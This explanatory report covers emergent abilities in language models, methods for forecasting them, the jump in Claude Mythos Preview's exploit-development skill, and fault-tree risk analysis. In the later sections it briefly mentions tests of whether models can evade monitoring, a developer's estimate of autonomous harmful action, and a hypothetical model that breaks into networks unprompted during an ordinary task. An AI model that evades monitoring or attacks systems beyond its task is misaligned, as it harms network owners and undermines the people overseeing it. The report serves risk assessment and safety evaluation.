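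### Why would an ability appear suddenly?

The simplest explanation is that hard tasks are chains of easier ones. It predicts that longer chains will need larger models, that small models will occasionally succeed, and that partial credit will turn the jump into a slope. GPT-3's arithmetic results fit all three predictions. Some theories of how skills combine give different predictions. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses the smooth fall in loss to derive that combinations of skills should appear at about the same scale as the skills themselves. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network and assumes that a model can do a task only if a path connects all the skills it requires. Such networks can go from mostly disconnected to mostly connected over a narrow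 range, so the theory predicts a true threshold in model size.

Another possibility is that models learn skills whole, one at a time. In Michaud, Liu and colleagues' *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), a model learns skills in order of how often they are useful, with the rarest last. Each arrives suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly. If a skill matters for one prediction in 10,000, and learning it halves the error on those predictions, the average loss falls by about 0.005%, which is too little to notice on a graph. The theory predicts that single abilities will jump even under continuous scores. In line with this, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

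*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for usually treating skills as independent. If some skills are prerequisites for others, the order in which models learn them should be more stable than the timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports this pattern across six model sizes with three seeds each. When a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps, but with every seed, models learned easy tasks early and hard ones late. An evaluator who knew the prerequisites of a dangerous ability could watch for those.

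If Wu and Lo are right about competing trends, evaluators may be able to find a warning in data they already have. While the overall score is flat, they can split the questions by difficulty and see the scores for each group changing. This doesn't help when an ability is absent for some other reason, and the evidence so far comes mainly from multiple-choice tests.

These explanations can apply to different abilities, or all to the same one. For example, a cyberattack might require 20 steps, one of which depends on a skill the model acquires suddenly.

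### Does smooth progress remove the safety problem?

When the mirage paper appeared, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, responded to the worry about unpredictable abilities by writing that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". The reasoning is that if a model's underlying performance improves smoothly, new abilities shouldn't come as a surprise.

But a risk assessor wants to know how often a model could complete a harmful task, and completion is all-or-nothing. If an attack on a computer network needs 20 steps, a fault tree would join them with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, as in the table. When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the attack's success rate rises from one in eight to four in five, although the average number of correct steps rises only from 18 to 19.8. Partial credit is useful for understanding the model, but the harm depends on the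 exact-match score.

The effect gets stronger as tasks get longer. With a constant accuracy p, the number of steps that a model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is 69 steps for an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation. Sinha and colleagues make this argument about the economic value of AI, and it applies equally to harm. In their running-total task, the strongest model they tested in 2025, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in one turn. The runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

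For realistic tasks, the formula is only a rough guide. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. Ord calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if the risk of failure were constant from minute to minute, the task length for an 80% success rate would be about a third of the length for 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve of success rate against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

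Ruiqi Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models had to carry out a series of steps that a program could check. When the series was twice as long, the models did worse even on the first steps, which both versions shared. An evaluator who tests short tasks and multiplies the results could therefore overestimate what a model can do. Other factors, such as the ability to notice and repair mistakes, can make the estimate too low. Suppose a model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time learns to catch half its errors and gets a second try at those steps. Its chance of completing all 20 rises from 12% to 32%, though its first-try accuracy is unchanged.

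An attacker may also be able to retry the whole task. An evaluator could easily dismiss a success rate of about 1% per attempt, but 100 independent attempts would give about a 69% chance of at least one success (using the unrounded rate from the table). Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, because retries help much less when a model either can do a task or can't. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

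One safety advantage of smooth progress is that evaluators can measure it before the model completes any harmful task. To benefit from this, they must know the steps involved and measure them precisely. If the true accuracy per step is somewhere between 0.93 and 0.97, the chance of completing 20 steps is between 23% and 54%. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is often hard to devise a smooth measure for a complex task, and that attempts to predict abilities before scaling up have had mixed results.

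### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The largest body of evidence against sharp jumps comes from Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarise. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores rose and fell in gradual waves as models grew. This is good evidence about models in general but weaker evidence about any one family, because if each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve will be smooth, just as Zhao and colleagues' average over seeds was smoother than many of their single runs.

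*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the disagreement has narrowed. It is now hard to deny that all-or-nothing scores can make progress look like a jump, or that some abrupt changes still appear with continuous scoring. Much of the remaining argument is about which abilities belong in which group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that researchers who claim a real change should identify a new mechanism inside the model and intervene on it, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. Berti and colleagues favour a similar standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not yet been tested against it.

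Most of the evidence for real jumps comes from models far smaller than the ones that worry risk assessors. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times with different seeds, and at current prices nobody is likely to. A developer usually trains its largest model once. If a model of that size had a 30% chance of acquiring a dangerous skill, the developer's tests would probably find nothing, and the developer would have little idea that a second run of the same training could turn out differently.

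## Can a sudden capability be predicted before the model is trained?

Developers can sometimes predict a sudden capability before they train the model, if a test for it exists. In 2026, researchers forecast a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems to within three percentage points, using only models that had at most a thousandth of its training compute and scored close to zero on the same problems. A forecast like this requires the problems, and usually worked solutions too. For an ability that nobody has thought to test, forecasters have only general measures of progress. The most common of these, pretraining loss, has become a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

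### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer first trains several small models and measures their loss, which tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = α·C^(−β)

Here C is the training compute, L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and the developer estimates α and β from the small models. The second step is to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to the score on a particular task:

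y = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

In this formula b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at the halfway point and k is the steepness. To forecast a large model's score, the developer uses the first formula to calculate the model's loss from its planned compute, then puts that loss into the second.

Suppose β is 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss L by 11%. On a four-option test, let b be 0.25, a 0.75, L₀ 2.0 and k 20. A model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25.2%, which can't be distinguished from guessing on a test of 1,000 questions. A model with 16 times the compute has a loss of 2.0 and scores 62.5%. A developer whose largest model is still at 2.3 may know β well but can learn almost nothing about L₀ or k from the flat scores. Even a developer who knew L₀ and k would need to forecast the loss very accurately, since near the middle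 of the curve a 1% error in the loss moves the score by about seven points.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step by itself, giving the S-shaped curves each model's true loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. The average error over 66 tasks was 3.56 percentage points. Many scores barely vary, so this is less impressive than it sounds. On the MMLU exam, the curves were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 3.9 for always predicting the average score of earlier models. Errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar models.

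The best-known negative result is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) by Lourie, Hu and Cho. They reanalysed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, add that researchers had not tried these forecasting methods on the hardest reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. A risk assessor would care more about those tests than about the easier ones behind the 39% figure.

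### Using models that others have trained

A forecaster who can't train many models can use published ones instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with about 100 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, the researchers first reduced each model's scores to a few numbers for general ability. Within a family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families get more ability from the same compute than others. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating general ability to the score on the task of interest. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves, and GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from simpler tests.

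The method works only if enough published models score above chance on something related to the task. It also doesn't show by itself how long a fitted curve will stay accurate as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined this with about 7,000 models. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute, after any further training. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimates were 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. A near-maximum score like this is more useful to a risk assessor than an average, because an attacker can choose the best model available.

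Zhang and colleagues fitted the limits to the models of one period, usually three months, and checked them against the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most 4% of new models exceeded it, compared with the intended 2%. On the mathematics benchmark, the limit kept rising as developers got more out of the same compute. They made these checks only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so the results don't show whether the limits hold for larger models. They acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit, and the analyst would learn of it only when newer models started to exceed the old one.

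Forecasts from compute also depend on knowing how much compute past models used, which outsiders have to guess for the leading commercial models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates. A forecaster who overestimates the compute behind past models will underestimate what a given amount of compute can achieve.

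### Making the task easier

When small models score zero on a task, researchers can't tell from the scores how close the models are to succeeding. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues addressed this by training small models further on examples of the task. With more examples, scores begin to rise at a smaller model size. The researchers varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to how this size changed, and extrapolated back to zero examples to estimate the size at which a model without this extra training should begin to succeed. They tested the method on four benchmarks and in some cases correctly predicted success for models with up to four times the compute.

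A new method predicts capabilities much further ahead in scale by giving models hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked. Without hints, models trained on the same recipe scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training reached about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

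Scores also rose smoothly as the hints grew. If C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help, the score above a flat floor is an S-shaped function of

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

so help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of compute from small models with hints, then set H to zero and read off the score of a large model without any.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Their forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a second model helps to choose each word. This helper had 8 billion parameters and could see the solution,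 so a developer wouldn't need a helper as capable as the planned model.

Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These results exclude any family in which every model scored zero without hints, because the forecast would have been trivial. Those cases matter to a safety team because a method that often predicts abilities that never appear would lead to needless precautions, and people would eventually ignore it. The 1,000-fold forecast is also a single result, for one model on one benchmark.

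### Forecasting from the model's own probabilities

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution. Patel and colleagues took solutions from stronger models, which stood in for experts, and recorded the probability that the model under study gave to each word or part of a word. They calculated 80 statistics from these probabilities, such as how often the model's most probable word matched the one in the expert solution, with extra weight on rare words. They then trained a program to rank models using these statistics.

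Patel and colleagues tested the program on 18 models, with 600 million to 70 billion parameters, and six hard benchmarks. On benchmarks the program had not seen, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. A developer can use a ranking to judge which of two models is more likely to have an ability, but a fault tree requires a probability. Another experiment came closer to providing one. In it, they followed the statistics during training and forecast scores over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

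Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast how a model's scores change during training. They used 9,504 curves showing how small models' scores changed during training, together with the models' losses on individual pieces of text. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network forecast the scores for the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves. It also gave each forecast a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 77.6% of the time.

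That range is what an analyst would want for a Monte Carlo simulation. But the forecast comes after a fifth of the training is done, so a developer could use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start one. The largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters.

### What the errors do to a risk model

Suppose an analyst uses a forecast score as the probability that a model succeeds at one step of a harmful task. If the forecast is 50%, an error of 4.3 points hardly matters, because the true figure would be between about 46% and 54%. The space shuttle's analysts accepted a much wider range, 225-fold, for a leaking seal.

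The same error is serious when the forecast is low. If the forecast is 1%, the actual success rate could be zero or 5.3%. A rate of 5.3% would raise the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 63% to 99.6%. This part of the scale matters most for sudden capabilities because they start from low scores.

Long tasks also magnify the error. If the forecast accuracy is 90% per step, an error of 4.3 points either way puts the chance of completing 20 independent steps anywhere from 5% to 31%. An error of 21 points, the median for ordinary scaling laws in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, puts it anywhere from 0.06% to 100%, a range too wide to be useful. Both errors are medians, so half of the forecasts were worse.

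The most dangerous probability to enter in a fault tree is zero. A scaling law fitted to smaller models that all scored zero on a task may well predict zero for the next model too. If that zero goes under an AND gate, the whole combination of events drops out of the total risk, however likely the other events are. An analyst would do better to enter a small probability with a wide range and see how much the total depends on it.

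Chance differences between training runs cause a different problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several runs at each smaller size, as forecasters should when they can. But suppose that 30% of runs produce a model that succeeds 80% of the time and the rest produce one that never succeeds. Even a perfect forecast of the average, 24%, would be far from the success rate of any actual model, so the analyst should enter both possible models with their probabilities.

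### Pretraining loss no longer suffices

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own measurements in log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. If the logarithms are natural, a log-perplexity of 0.9 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 41% on average (geometric mean), and 0.7 means about 50%.

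The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. A developer would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

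Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is excellent for research, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), a single score for general ability computed from many benchmarks. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

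| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal observes that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not the upper bound that a safety analysis needs.

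Loss and measured capability have also moved at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that in the middle of those years, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

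In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that OpenAI's models improved in this way while their loss was nearly flat. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it would not reflect such an improvement.

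How far a forecast from pretraining alone falls short probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models scored close to the best results that further training had achieved at the same compute on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. Such a forecast may therefore be adequate for a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, but much too low for its ability to carry out a long series of steps.

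Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one company's models split the same code into 10% more tokens, a model as good as one with a loss of 0.70 would have a loss of 0.64 and appear to be already past Pachocki's window. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, suspects that a developer could easily make the loss worse while barely affecting the abilities that matter.

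Kaplan also worried that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index measures what a finished model can do better than loss does, but developers can calculate it only once they have a model to test.

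### Abilities without a test

Forecast errors have been published only for known benchmarks. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer must first write a test for it, which is possible even if no current model can pass. Patel and colleagues suggest that experts could work with AI to write solutions in fields that models have not yet mastered, such as drug discovery. Solutions for biological weapons would themselves be dangerous, so few people could safely hold them. If an ability is beyond every expert, nobody can write the solution.

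Pachocki's expectation for the window between 0.70 and 0.68 is different because it does not name any ability. He writes of the new capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today". Mowshowitz quotes a blunter comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A safety team could reasonably schedule extra testing around a forecast like Pachocki's, but it provides no event to put in a fault tree.

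An analyst could put such abilities in the "other" category that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed for unlisted scenarios. To estimate its probability, the analyst might count how many surprising abilities accompanied each past drop in loss, much as an engineer counts failures per hour of operation. This method would have worked badly for OpenAI's models. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the analyst would have expected almost no surprises in the years when reasoning models arrived.

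## What did the Claude Mythos Preview jump show?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, showed that a dangerous ability can improve greatly from one model to the next even if the developer isn't training for it. The size of the gain is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyberattack skills, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Many of the tests that could have measured the gain more precisely were too easy for the model.

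### A by-product of better coding

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model in a new tier above Opus, which according to SecurityWeek had been Anthropic's most powerful. Its skills at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and developing exploits (programs that use those flaws) caused concern. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for either skill. In a passage that Claw Times quotes, the company writes that they "emerged as a downstream consequence" of broader progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic's explanation in *Project Glasswing* is that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find the software's flaws.

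"Emerged" here means that nobody aimed for the ability, not that earlier models lacked it. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic was already testing for this skill, so an analyst could easily have added it to a fault tree. But the analyst would probably have given it a probability of 1% or less, which would have been far too low within two months.

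The 181 exploits make Mythos Preview's skill look broader than it was. Anthropic later turned the task into a formal test, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models when the testers removed those two bugs. Altogether it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

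### Anthropic's own trend line

Anthropic measured the overall gain with its capability index, AECI. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version, a model with ability θ gets a score of

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty d, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit the available scores, which in Anthropic's case cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

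Anthropic checked for acceleration by plotting its best score over time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three previous models marked the breakpoint. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. In the second case, Mythos Preview is the only model after the break, so the steeper slope depends on a single score and on how soon Anthropic announced the model.

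The distance from the old line depends less on these choices. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the old line, about 1 point above it.

Even the 5.8 points are uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a test of 100 questions, one wrong answer in the key could account for the difference between 98% and 99%. Anthropic also acknowledges that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

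Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which each point always represents the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. Converting points to months doesn't solve this, because it extends a straight line beyond the data, and a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. Results on particular tasks avoid the problem.

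### Thirty-two steps through a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Other models had also improved quickly since then, so this figure alone is not evidence of a jump.

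AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it, but Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The increase from zero complete runs to three comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, since the average number of steps completed rose by less than 40%. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

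Ten attempts is also a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, all three successes would come from the first model about one time in ten. An analyst building a fault tree could say only that the true success rate was probably between 7% and 65%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later. It finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The early Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had each finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic gave to its partners. A safety analysis based on the earlier checkpoint would therefore have been out of date within a few months, even though the model's name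 had not changed.

These tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The simulated networks had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. But the results may also understate what the model can do, because scores were still rising when each attempt reached its limit of 100 million tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, that many tokens cost at most $12,500, and a well-funded attacker could easily spend more.

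### Better at exploiting flaws, perhaps not at finding them

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into an index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on this index, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval from 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits.

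The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they may simply have searched harder. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

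The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

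### A jump, a faster trend or a gap in the tests?

METR no longer had enough long tasks to measure Mythos Preview properly. It tested an early version in March and estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. The Decoder gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. If task length doubles about every four months, that interval covers about 11 months of progress. METR (2026) had pointed out in January that comparisons between models are a little more precise, because some of the error affects all models alike. Even so, the measure could hardly distinguish a model on the trend from one seven months ahead of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

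AISI had the same difficulty. Evaluators estimate the longest task a model can handle from the point where it starts to fail, but Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

Tests that are too easy can hide a jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Some comparisons also used the early checkpoint, which really was similar to GPT-5.5. The gap appeared when researchers introduced harder tests and ran the April version.

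Easy tests can also make steady progress look like a jump. If three generations of models all get nearly full marks on one test, and evaluators then run only the newest model on a harder one, they may credit it with everything the last three generations gained. Running the older models on the harder test too avoids this mistake. Anthropic did so with the Firefox task and AISI with its network simulation, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on both. So a lack of harder tests doesn't account for the gain in exploit development.

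The evidence for a faster trend comes partly from AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Because two companies did this at around the same time, it is hard to attribute to one lucky discovery. However, AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are a one-off break or the start of a new trend.

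Later models give some reason to doubt that the acceleration lasted. Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend line, but this is weak evidence because it belongs to a lower tier and came out too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help with research. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is a better comparison. Anthropic describes it as modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. On one benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%.

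An acceleration would be more likely to last if AI were causing it. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also requires computing power. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human researchers and keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from scale.

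Exploit development most likely made a real jump, on top of a trend that was already speeding up. Nobody has shown a jump in finding vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic did about it

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so before staff started using it widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. The review was Anthropic's first of this kind. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in a short review.

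Anthropic then decided against a general release, though its safety policy did not require this. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

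Anthropic's head start was short. Logan Graham, who leads its dangerous-capability testing team, expected other developers to have comparable models in 6 to 18 months. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for limited release. Anthropic later wrote that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. By June it had given another model, Claude Fable 5, classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8.

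Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement, rated the risk that the model might act harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For example, its checks had failed to catch some faulty training tasks before the model trained on them. The company considered the errors in these processes tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

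The system card describes another error, a software bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context in some tests, even when they could handle a million. A bug like this can also produce a false jump if it limits the old model but not the new one. Anthropic reran the Opus 4.6 tests, and its conclusions did not change.

Anthropic had less evidence for judging whether Mythos Preview could greatly speed up AI research. The model beat the best human results on every task in the test suite that had ruled this out for earlier models, so the suite could no longer do so. The company concluded that the model fell short, based mainly on staff experience with it, but was less confident than it had been for any previous model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

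The jump also weakened an argument based on experience with earlier models. Those models had shown no sign of pursuing harmful goals of their own, which was a reason to expect the same of a similar successor. But Mythos Preview differed more from Opus 4.6 than previous models had from their predecessors, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight. The company therefore had weaker evidence about the behavior of a model that could do more damage than earlier ones.

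## Which fault-tree assumptions fail when a capability appears with scale?

When a larger model gains an ability that earlier models lacked, all five assumptions can fail, but some failures matter far more than others. An out-of-date probability makes the risk estimate wrong by a limited factor. Treating the steps of a task as independent can make the estimate hundreds of times too low. Omitting the new ability from the tree is worse than either, because the analyst may strengthen the wrong safeguard and see no sign of the mistake. But if the analyst can name the ability in advance, a fault tree is still useful for planning what to do when it appears.

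A tree with three basic events is enough to show most of this. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its next model for a damaging cyberattack. The attack works only if the model is capable of it (K). The criminals also need access, so they must either get their requests past the developer's misuse filter (F) or steal the model's parameters and run it without the filter (W). The chance of a damaging attack is then

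T = K·F + K·W

If K has probability 0.01, F 0.05 and W 0.01, and somebody is certain to try, the total is about 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.0006.

### An ability that is not in the tree

Now suppose the new model can also break into computer networks unprompted, while doing an ordinary job for an honest customer. Nobody listed this event, N, which has a true probability of 0.002. There is no malicious request for the filter to catch and nobody needs to steal anything, so N is a cut set by itself:

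T = K·F + K·W + N

The true total is 0.0026, more than four times the calculated one.

A factor of four is small by the standards of risk analysis. The bigger problem is that the old tree would misdirect the developer's spending. It attributes five-sixths of the risk to the filter, so the developer would sensibly spend its money there, but a perfect filter would remove less than a fifth of the real risk. Perfect filtering and perfect security together would reduce the calculated risk to zero but leave the real risk at 0.002.

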